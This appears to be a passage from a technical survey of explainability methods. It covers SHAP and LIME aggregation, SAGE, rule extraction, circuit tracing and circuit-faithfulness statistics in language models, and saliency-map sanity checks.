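The average of −1 and 1 is 0, and by symmetry the value at (−1, 0) is also 0. At the other two points, $x_1$ adds nothing in either order. So $x_1$ has a SHAP value of 0 on all the data, and the credit goes to $x_2$, whose SHAP value at (1, 0) is 1. Discarding the feature with the lower average would therefore remove $x_1$, the only feature needed.

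The problem comes from the model's outputs of −3 at (1, 1) and (1, −1), two points that are not in the data. Marginal filling creates them by combining the $x_1$ of one data point with the $x_2$ of another, and the model's behaviour there masks its behaviour on the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their own counterexamples with a linear program. Because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs, the program could require a SHAP value of 0 throughout the data while maximising the difference in output between two points with the same $x_2$.

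Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve this by using the extended support, which contains every combination of the individual feature values found in the data, including combinations that no data point has. For the four data points, it is a grid of nine points. They prove that a model's output can be computed without a feature everywhere on the extended support if and only if the feature's SHAP value is 0 at every point in it. At (1, 1), the SHAP value of $x_1$ is −2, so the model uses $x_1$.

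The proof writes the SHAP values of feature $i$ as a difference between two averages:

$$\Phi_i f = A_i f - B_i f$$

Here $A_i f$ averages the outputs over sets of known features that include $i$, and $B_i f$ averages them over sets that do not. $B_i f$ never depends on feature $i$, so if the SHAP values are all 0, the two averages are equal and $A_i f$ does not depend on feature $i$ either. The hard part is to show that $f$ itself then does not depend on it. The proof shows that $A_i$ is invertible, so the averaging loses no information about $f$, and that its inverse turns functions that do not depend on feature $i$ into functions that also do not depend on it. The invertibility argument uses Lie algebras, a tool for studying operations whose order matters.

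An exact 0 is rare in practice, so a second theorem covers small values. Suppose the outputs lie between 0 and 1, there are $d$ features, and the average absolute SHAP value of feature $i$ is at most $\varepsilon$. If the features are made independent, both for computing the SHAP values and for averaging them, some function $g$ that ignores feature $i$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(X^*) - g(X^*))^2\right] < d^2\varepsilon,$$

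where $X^*$ is a random input with independent features. In practice, this only requires an extra step before the usual calculation: randomly permute each column of the data table separately, then run KernelSHAP on the permuted table and average the absolute values. A third theorem gives almost the same bound for this procedure, with $\varepsilon$ increased by the sampling error of KernelSHAP. It holds whether or not KernelSHAP estimates the true Shapley values well.

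The bound is weak when there are many features. A constant output of 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25, so the theorem is useful only if $d^2\varepsilon$ is below that. With 10 features, $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.0025, and with 100 features, below 0.000025. The bound also applies to the average error on permuted data. If the real data occupy a region that makes up 1% of the permuted data, the average error in that region could be up to 100 times the bound.

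Permuting the columns can also make a feature look more necessary than it is. In the example with four points, permuting raises the average for $x_1$ from 0 to 0.5. The average for $x_2$ is also 0.5, although the model can do without $x_2$ on the real data. A low score is therefore a reason to discard a feature, but a high score may reflect only what the model does with impossible inputs.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed their counterexamples deliberately and do not show that ordinary training produces such models. They mention that earlier work exploited the same gap to make an unfair algorithm look fair, so the problem matters most when the model's developer has a reason to hide how it behaves. They also note that scientists seldom use the averages to discard features and mostly use them to choose which features to study further. They recommend other methods for people who only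 want to select features.

### Averaging LIME explanations of text

The choice of average matters even without such a construction. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) presents GALE, a set of ways to aggregate LIME explanations, and compares three scores for a word. Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight of word $j$ in the explanation of document $i$.

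| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| LIME importance | square root of the sum of $\lvert W_{ij}\rvert$ over all documents |
| Average importance | mean of $\lvert W_{ij}\rvert$ over the documents in which the word has a non-zero weight |
| Homogeneity-weighted importance | LIME importance, reduced for words whose weights are spread over many classes |

The first rule, from Ribeiro and colleagues, favours common words. Suppose "the" has a weight of 0.01 in each of 10,000 documents, while "goalie" has a weight of 0.5 in each of 50. LIME importance ranks "the" above "goalie", with scores of 10 and 5, whereas average importance ranks "goalie" higher, with 0.5 against 0.01.

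The third score measures the spread over classes by the entropy $H_j$ and multiplies the LIME importance by

$$1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}.$$

This factor is 1 for the words most concentrated in one class and 0 for those spread most evenly across classes, so it moves "the" far down the ranking.

Van der Linden and colleagues tested the rankings on two neural networks. One labelled the sentiment of sentences as positive or negative, and the other sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They removed the highest-ranked words from each document one at a time and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. Removing words by LIME importance lowered it only slightly more than removing random words, and no more for the first few words. The other two scores did clearly better, with average importance slightly ahead for sentiment and homogeneity-weighted importance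 ahead for the 20 topics.

That last difference makes sense. With two classes, evidence against one is evidence for the other. With 20 classes, a word that matters a lot for hockey may have small weights in posts on other topics, and these lower its average weight.

However, the test favours average importance, because the best word to remove from a single document is the one with the largest effect there, regardless of how many other documents contain it. Summed importance instead measures how much a word contributes over the whole collection. Still, a ranking whose first few words matter no more than random ones is a poor summary for either purpose.

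Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2024), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, found the same bias towards frequent words that have little effect when they aggregated anchors, the rules under which most inputs keep the same label. They reduced the bias with a statistical model of the noise in the anchor algorithm. They also made the search for the most influential words up to 30 times faster, cutting it from hours to minutes with a very mild loss of quality.

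### Measuring the loss directly

Another approach is to measure how much each feature helps the model over the whole task. SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, computes the Shapley values of

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(F_\varnothing, Y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(F_S(X), Y)],$$

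the amount by which the features in $S$ reduce the average loss. $F_\varnothing$ is the model's average output. This is the risk game with a constant added, so the values add up to the total improvement over always giving that average output.

A feature that helps with both classes reduces the loss in both, so its contributions don't cancel simply because the classes have opposite labels. SAGE also separates the two features of $x_1 + x_2$ when the label is $x_1$, giving them the values 1 and −1 found earlier for the risk game, whereas the mean absolute SHAP value is 1 for both.

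SAGE values equal the average of the Shapley values for the loss on each input. Covert and colleagues estimate this average directly by sampling sets of features in random orders. This took between 100 and 10,000 times fewer model runs than explaining each input separately and averaging the results. The spread of the estimates also gives a confidence interval for each feature and shows when to stop sampling.

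To test the scores, they trained new models on several thousand subsets of the features in each of five datasets. They then checked whether subsets with a higher total importance gave better models. SAGE had the highest correlation on three datasets and came close on the other two, but its lead over permutation importance was tiny:

| Dataset | SAGE | Permutation importance | Each feature on its own |
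|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.967 |
| Bike rentals | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.959 |
| Credit quality | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Breast cancer subtypes | 0.861 | 0.858 | 0.872 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.487 | 0.486 | 0.487 |

This is weak support for using the method that needs more computation just to predict which features make a good model. SAGE did better in a different test on the digits, where it was the most effective at identifying important pixels. It also helped to find faults. When Covert and colleagues changed the units of call duration in the bank data from minutes to seconds or hours, that feature's SAGE value changed, which revealed the problem.

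SAGE doesn't necessarily avoid the problem of impossible inputs. Covert and colleagues define it with conditional filling but use marginal filling in practice, because conditional samples are hard to obtain. For the same four points and the model $x_1(1 - 4x_2^2)$, with $x_1$ as the label and squared error as the loss, marginal filling gives $x_1$ a SAGE value of −0.5 and $x_2$ a value of 1. The negative value wrongly implies that $x_1$ makes the predictions worse, when the model is always right because it uses $x_1$. Conditional filling gives the correct values, 0.5 and 0.

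*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) criticises SAGE because it can credit correlated features that the model never uses, the known drawback of conditional filling. The paper adds that most features end up with some importance, which makes the explanation unwieldy. SAGE is also not necessarily suited to selecting features. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples showing that the Shapley axioms alone do not guarantee a good subset. For instance, two identical features would get the same high score, though a model needs only one of them.

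### Choosing a few explanations

A task-level explanation can also be a small selection of sample-level ones. SP-LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed along with LIME, chooses which inputs to show to a person who has time for only $B$ explanations. It scores each feature by its LIME importance $I_j$ and then looks for a set $V$ of inputs whose explanations cover as much importance as possible:

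$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\left[\text{feature } j \text{ appears in an explanation in } V\right] I_j$$

Finding the best set is computationally hard, so SP-LIME adds one input at a time, always choosing the one that increases coverage most. This always achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Suppose the explanations of two posts both contain "Posting" (importance 5) and "Host" (importance 4), and that of a third contains only "God" (importance 2). With a budget of two posts, SP-LIME picks one of the first two and then the third, because the remaining post from the first pair would add no new words.

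Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with people who knew about religion but weren't experts in machine learning. They compared the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" with a version trained without many such words. The second was less accurate on held-out posts, at 88.6%, but more accurate on the web pages, at 69.0%. Each person saw six explanations of up to six words and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. According to Madsen and colleagues, 75% chose correctly when the posts were picked at random, and more did so when SP-LIME selected them.

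The experiment shows that the selection helps people notice bad features, but not that the selected posts represent the model as a whole, an objection that van der Linden and colleagues raise. Their results also cast doubt on the importance scores that SP-LIME relies on. SP-LIME counts a feature as covered once it appears in one explanation, so a reader may never learn that the feature has the opposite effect in other posts.

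SP-LIME is also slow for large models because it needs an explanation of every candidate input. Ribeiro and colleagues took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image network, so explaining predictions for 1,000 images at that speed would take about a week.

ExplainReduce, by Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, chooses explanations by how well they imitate the model. It requires each explanation $g_i$ to be a small model that can make predictions for other inputs, such as a linear formula. Many local formulas turn out to be nearly interchangeable. ExplainReduce therefore looks for a small set $S$, the proxies, that minimises

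$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \min_{i \in S} \ell\left(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)\right),$$

the average error when each input uses the proxy that suits it best. A second version maximises the share of inputs for which some proxy has an error below a chosen limit, and a third balances the two aims. All three add one proxy at a time, with the same 63% guarantee for the coverage or the reduction in error.

In tests on 12 datasets, about five proxies often imitated the model as well as 500 local explanations did, and sometimes better. A random sample of 500 explanations was generally enough to start from. In one physics dataset, four proxies described how a classifier separates particle sprays produced by quarks from those produced by gluons. They agreed with known theory, for example in treating wider sprays as a sign of gluons.

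Choosing the best proxy for an input requires knowing the model's output, which makes coverage look better than it is. With five formulas to choose from, one may come close to the output by chance. The comparison with the 500 explanations is fairer, because Seppäläinen and colleagues gave each new input the proxy of its nearest neighbour in the training data. On a dataset about income, however, a single linear model was accurate enough for only about 60% of the training inputs, yet it imitated the classifier better on new inputs than the full set of local explanations did. It therefore makes sense to try a single linear model first.

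Seppäläinen and colleagues also point out that their method ignores where each proxy's inputs lie. Those inputs may be scattered, in which case the reader has several formulas but no simple rule for when each applies. PCEvE could not use the method as it stands, because the histogram of one drawing doesn't predict the logits of another.

### Extracting rules

Rules state where they apply. CFIRE, by Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, builds them from local explanations of tabular data. For each class that the model predicts, it follows these steps:

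1. Explain every input and keep the features that account for more than 1% of the total attribution.
2. Find groups of features that are important together in at least 1% of the class's inputs. Keep only groups to which no feature can be added without losing some of these inputs.
3. For each group, draw the smallest box around the inputs that share it, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature.
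4. If a box contains too many inputs from other classes, divide it with a decision tree.
5. Choose boxes one at a time until they cover the class, always taking the one that covers the most remaining inputs.

For a network that classifies irises, one resulting rule is that a flower is a Setosa if its petals are 1 to 1.7 cm long and 0.1 to 0.5 cm wide.

Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets, because equally accurate networks can differ in how easy they are to explain. They called a set of rules complete if it had at least one rule for every class and its precision was better than chance. CFIRE failed this test for only 13 networks. Anchors failed for 564 when limited to the same number of rules as CFIRE, and for 65 with no limit. Without the limit, anchors needed 2.2 times as many rules as CFIRE on average, but they imitated the networks better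 on 8 of the 14 datasets. CFIRE's main advantage is therefore that its lists are short and rarely leave out a class.

CFIRE can use any local method that marks important features. Müller and colleagues ran it with KernelSHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients and kept the rules that agreed best with the network. For one network that predicts whether a person will donate blood, two of these methods gave the following rules:

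| Local method | Rule for "will donate" | Rule for "will not donate" | Agreement with the network (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | last donation 1 to 4 months ago, and total amount between 1,250 and 8,500 | total amount between 250 and 4,250 | 0.899 |
| Integrated Gradients | total amount between 4,625 and 8,500 | last donation up to 23 months ago, and first donation 2 to 98 months ago | 0.895 |

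F1 combines how often the rules are right with how many inputs they cover, and its maximum is 1. The two sets imitate the network almost equally well, but the first uses a recent donation to predict another, while the second mentions the time since the last donation only in rules that predict no donation. Agreement with the network's outputs is therefore not enough to determine which set, if either, describes what the network relies on.

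## Single prompts and whole tasks in language models

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a logit to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A sample is therefore one prompt with one next token, and a task is a set of prompts that call for the same behaviour, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject.

Explanations of language models have no standard class level. The closest equivalent is the set of prompts with the same answer, but a model may reach one answer in many ways. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". They looked for an internal unit active on all twelve and found none.

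Much of this research explains a model's outputs by its internal components instead of its inputs. Most language models are transformers, whose main components are attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token separately. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. An edge is a link between two components, and a circuit is a set of components or edges that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour.

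### Tracing a single prompt

An attribution graph shows which internal units contributed to an output, and through which other units. Ameisen and colleagues build one as follows:

1. They train a second network, a transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the transcoder uses a much larger number of units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of them active at each token.
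2. They adapt the transcoder to the prompt. They copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed, and wherever the transcoder's output is wrong, they add an error term that corrects it.
3. They compute the edge from each source feature $s$ to each later feature $t$ as $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effect of one unit of that activity on the target. The edges into a feature add up to its total input.
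4. They remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. They group similar features by hand, then change the features in the original model to test what the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". There is also a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and led the model to name other state capitals. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland led it to answer "Sacramento".

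The replacement is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because the graph predicted a specific new answer. Some other checks are weaker. Lindsey and colleagues explain that effects on features in layers before the end of the intervention agree with the graph by construction, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

The adapted transcoder also reproduces the model's output exactly, but the error terms guarantee this. Without them, the largest transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model matched that model's most likely next token on only 50% of test prompts. The test prompts were ones the model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

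The graph's most serious gap is that it cannot show why a head attended to one token and not another, because the attention patterns are fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to features that mark the token after "(B)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. When the model refused a scrambled request for malware, nearly all the nodes for the request were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why it refused. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even when the output is explained by a feature being suppressed.

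Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from these successes, so they show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making such graphs for models with public weights.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses the gap in attention. Its method, ACC++, takes one head attending to one token and splits the head's input into signals. Each signal is the part of an earlier component's output that lies along one direction the head is sensitive to. ACC++ removes the most important signals until the attention falls below a threshold, then repeats this for the components that produced them. It needs only one run of the model and no transcoder.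 For the Dallas prompt in Google's Gemma-2 2B, the trace shows how the token "containing" receives information about "state" and is then matched with "Dallas".

A language model wrote descriptions of the signals. The description fitted the signal's strongest examples significantly better than it fitted random text for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma. ACC++ also treats each MLP layer as a single component, so it doesn't show what happens inside one.

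### From one graph to many prompts

The weights between transcoder features do not depend on the prompt, so in principle they describe the model's behaviour everywhere. In practice, many large weights connect features that are never active together and so have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rescale the weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by how active the two are together:

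$$V_{ij}^{*} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

This rescaling makes more of the strongest connections interpretable, but it hides inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, so the rescaled weight is 0.

Connections between features were easier to interpret when the prompts were restricted to a narrow task. Across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, most connections between the features involved were interpretable. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feeds into features for sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues found the connections mostly hard to understand outside such narrow tasks.

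### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known task-level circuit completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if a sentence begins with Mary and John going to the store and ends with "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, completes these sentences. They generated the prompts from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects, with the two names in either order. They measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. This difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

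They worked backwards from the logits and found a circuit of 26 important heads in seven groups. Of the three main groups, one detects that "John" occurs twice, another steers attention away from "John", and the third copies the remaining name to the output.

Removing a head meant replacing its output with its average output on sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. This deletes information about which name is repeated but keeps whatever the sentences have in common, such as their grammar. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between the names, but not how it predicts that a name should come next.

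In the table, $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the full model, $C$ the circuit and $K$ a set of heads removed from either. The symbol $\setminus$ means "without".

| Criterion | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(M) - F(C)\rvert$ is small | 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of 3.56 |
| Completeness | $\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\rvert$ is small for every $K$ in the circuit | small for random sets and whole groups, but up to 3.09 for sets found by a targeted search |
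| Minimality | for every head $v$ there is a $K$ for which $\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\rvert$ is large | at least 1% of 3.56 for every head |

Completeness is needed because a model can contain redundant circuits. If two identical circuits work in parallel, an explanation that includes only one is faithful but misses half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small. When they removed all three of the main heads that copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

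The result of 3.09 is a clear failure, because the circuit and the model differed by almost the whole original effect after certain heads were removed. The 1% threshold for minimality is also lenient. A smaller circuit that left out both the backup heads and the heads that lower the correct name's logit was about as faithful as the full one, so faithfulness alone could not have shown that those heads belonged in the circuit.

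Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding one that mentioned John again lowered it to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

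### What averaging over prompts hides

Automated methods build a task circuit by scoring every edge on every prompt. The score $S(e, x, x')$ is the change in the output for prompt $x$ when edge $e$ carries the activity it would have for an altered prompt $x'$. The task-level score is the average over $n$ prompts,

$$\hat S(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e, x_i, x'_i),$$

and the edges with the largest absolute averages form the circuit.

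Opposite effects cancel out, as they do in a signed mean over drawings, so the circuit can omit an edge that matters on every prompt. If two templates use different edges, the circuit may contain edges that no single prompt uses together.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact edge scores in GPT-2 small and found that a score's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With 1,000 independent prompts, the standard error would then be about 1.6% of the mean, so a precisely estimated mean can still describe individual prompts badly. Edge attribution patching (EAP), a faster method that estimates the scores from gradients, often gave a standard deviation larger than the mean.

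Averages can also hide that a circuit is unfaithful on individual prompts. If a circuit recovers 150% of the original effect on half of the prompts and 50% on the other half, its average is 100%, although it is off by 50 percentage points on every prompt. Wang and colleagues' measure has this weakness because it compares two averages. Taking the absolute gap on each prompt before averaging avoids it.

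A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the model and 4 in the circuit for one prompt, and 1 and 2 for another. Dividing the averages gives 3/3, or 100%. Averaging the percentages, 80% and 200%, gives 140%. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores for the indirect-object circuit. The middle half of the scores for single prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent.

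Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that this variation is largely harmless, because the extreme scores often come from dividing by a small number. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.5, the circuit recovers 5,000% of the effect but is off by only 0.49. This explains the outliers well but is less convincing for the spread in the middle half of the prompts, which a few tiny denominators could not produce.

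Circuits can also fail on single prompts for reasons unrelated to division. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for the prompts on which published circuits depart most from the full model. One of these circuits predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. On one prompt, the model correctly predicted "found" by a margin of about 4 logits, but the circuit's top prediction was "url", which the documentation had already covered.

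### Changing the prompts or the removal method

Miller and colleagues kept the indirect-object circuit the same and changed only how they removed the rest of the model. Removing edges instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. Scores were lower when they replaced activity with that from one other prompt instead of an average. They were also lower when heads were removed at every token instead of only where the circuit excludes them. With the settings that best match Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%.

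The method of removing activity partly determines the question being asked, as does the choice of filling for a covered part of an image. Setting activity to zero also deletes the information that a name should come next, so a faithful circuit has to include the components that supply it. Replacing it with an average over similar sentences keeps that information, so the circuit can leave those components out. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not define a best circuit.

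Méloux and colleagues measured how much a circuit depends on the sample of prompts by drawing 100 random samples with replacement from each dataset and building a circuit from each sample. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.561, below the 0.8 that they tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Paraphrasing the prompts gave an average of 0.799, but one of the three tasks had no paraphrases, so the higher average does not mean that paraphrasing matters less than sampling.

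Changing the settings could have a larger effect. In one model, two circuits for the same task had an index of 0.086. They had 10 and 28 edges, so they shared three. With those sizes, the index could have been at most 0.357, if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one. Yet both disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts.

Better estimates can reduce this instability. EAP-IG refines EAP by applying Integrated Gradients to the edges, along a path from the altered prompt to the original. Suppose an edge's activity rises by 2 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 1, then stays constant in the second half, where the gradient is 3. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gives 2 × 2 = 4, although the edge contributed only 2. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies the change in each step by the gradient at that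 step, which gives 2. Across different samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's.

### Statistical tests of a circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the requirements for a good circuit into three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit outperforms the full model on roughly half of the prompts (40% to 60%).
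- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains are unrelated to those of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit changes the score more than removing most randomly added edges would.

Two circuits that programmers had built into small models passed all three tests. The indirect-object circuit failed all three, and so did a circuit in GPT-2 small for choosing a later year than the one in the prompt. Of the two circuits found in smaller trained models, one passed two tests and the other passed one.

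The equivalence test considers only which of the two scores is higher, not by how much. The circuit that recovers 150% on half of the prompts and 50% on the other half would pass, while a circuit that was always worse by a negligible amount would fail. A pass is also weak evidence if there are few prompts, because the test assumes equivalence unless the data contradict it. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses a real difference.

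They also compared the circuits with random ones. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because a random circuit that lacks a tenth of the edges probably lacks some important ones. About 20% of the indirect-object circuit's edges, and about half of the edges in the circuit for years, could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

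### One circuit or several

Several studies from 2026 examine whether a task has a single circuit. Wu and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. People can phrase a task in countless ways, so Wu and colleagues doubt that a comprehensive task circuit is attainable.

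Smaller wording changes may matter less. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that, in models that rate texts, rewording the instruction changed a circuit about as much as using a different half of the data did.

Franco and colleagues found that single-prompt circuits for the indirect-object task form clear clusters, which in GPT-2 small depend on the order of the names. This agrees with *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which found subtle differences when the names swapped places, and with Miller and colleagues, who found the published circuit more faithful when the repeated name came first. Franco and colleagues also found that the heads receive different signals in different clusters, which is better evidence of distinct mechanisms than a lack of shared edges.

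Circuits that share few edges can still use the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how models continue a repeated sequence, such as completing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They built 75 circuits for five models from prompts with common or rare tokens. The circuits looked specialised, but edges found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small models they had trained to follow two separate rules.

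Makou and colleagues changed only how common the tokens were, so different templates could still use different mechanisms. But their result means that the low overlap Wu and colleagues found is not enough to show that they do. A more direct test is to run the circuit from each group of templates on the other group's prompts.

The answer also depends on the size of the components. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that give examples of a task with prompts that give instructions, and found that the two kinds shared 73% of the relevant attention heads on average. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), however, found that circuits made of large components such as heads are consistent but not specific to their task, so removing one task's circuit harms other tasks about as much as that one. It found that circuits made of single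 neurons are specific but inconsistent, although the indirect-object task was an exception because removing its neuron circuit left the model's accuracy unchanged.

Any such test should keep only the edges that belong to the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each selected component. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

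## Testing whether the explanation depends on the model

An explanation of a network should change when the network changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* proposes two tests of this. One scrambles the network's weights to destroy what it has learned, and the other trains a new network on shuffled labels. In both, the researcher explains the same input for the original and altered networks and measures how similar the explanations are. A method whose explanations stay the same is useless for finding faults in a network, because it would give the same explanation for a network that has learned nothing.

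### Scrambling weights and shuffling labels

The weight test works from the output layer down:

1. Explain an input with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and explain the same input again.
3. Scramble the next layer down as well, and repeat until no trained weights remain.
4. Plot the similarity to the original explanation after each step.

A variant scrambles one layer at a time and keeps all the others intact, to find out which layers the explanation depends on.

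For the label test, the researcher shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can distinguish the training images, so its weights are far from random. But it has learned nothing about how images relate to their true labels, and it does no better than chance on new images.

The paper ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large network for photographs, in 17 steps. It ran both tests on small networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. It used four measures of similarity:

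| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation | the order of the pixels by attribution |
| Rank correlation of absolute values | the same order, ignoring whether a pixel supports the class or counts against it |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches of the maps |
| Correlation of edge directions | which way the edges run in each part of the maps |

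To find out what counts as a low score, the paper compared random noise with gradient maps of 50 photographs. All four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. The maps from these two methods hardly changed, no matter how many layers were random. For one bone X-ray, Guided Backpropagation gave virtually the same map with a network trained to estimate children's ages as with one whose weights were all random. Theoretical work by Weili Nie and colleagues suggests that this happens because Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

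### Multiplying by the input

Whether Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input pass the test depends on whether the researcher keeps the signs of the attributions. After several steps of scrambling, a person could still make out the bird in the photograph, and SSIM and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed well above zero. But the ordinary rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, because the signs had changed.

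Scrambling the weights leaves the outline still visible because both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's value or by its distance from a baseline, and scrambling changes only the gradient. In the images of digits, the background is 0, so its attribution is 0 for any network, and the digit stands out.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured this effect by running Integrated Gradients with and without the multiplication. On Inception, the maps without it looked random from the third scrambled layer on, and their SSIM was about half as high. They also ran the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to label the sentiment of sentences. Both versions changed immediately, and the median cosine similarity was close to zero. BERT represents each token by a long list of numbers, and users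 add up the attributions of these numbers to get one score per token. Positive and negative values tend to cancel in that sum, and the lists, unlike images, have no outlines for the multiplication to preserve.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that such explanations are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images. However, they used SSIM for the images and cosine similarity for the text. When they used rank correlation for the images, it also fell to about zero after the first step, with or without the multiplication, so much of the difference may come from the choice of measure. Their advice to compute the explanation both ways is still sound and takes little extra work to follow.

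PCEvE has a mild form of the same problem. If a part of the drawing already has the colour the method uses to cover it, covering it changes nothing, so that part's bar is 0 for any network.

### Images in which there is only one thing to see

A trained network and a random one can have similar explanations that are both correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A trained network should therefore rely on the digit, and a random network may also respond to it, in which case both maps would correctly mark it.

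In their terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests it on. They therefore compare maps over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S$ is the map for image $x$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The probability is for task $t$ given the image.

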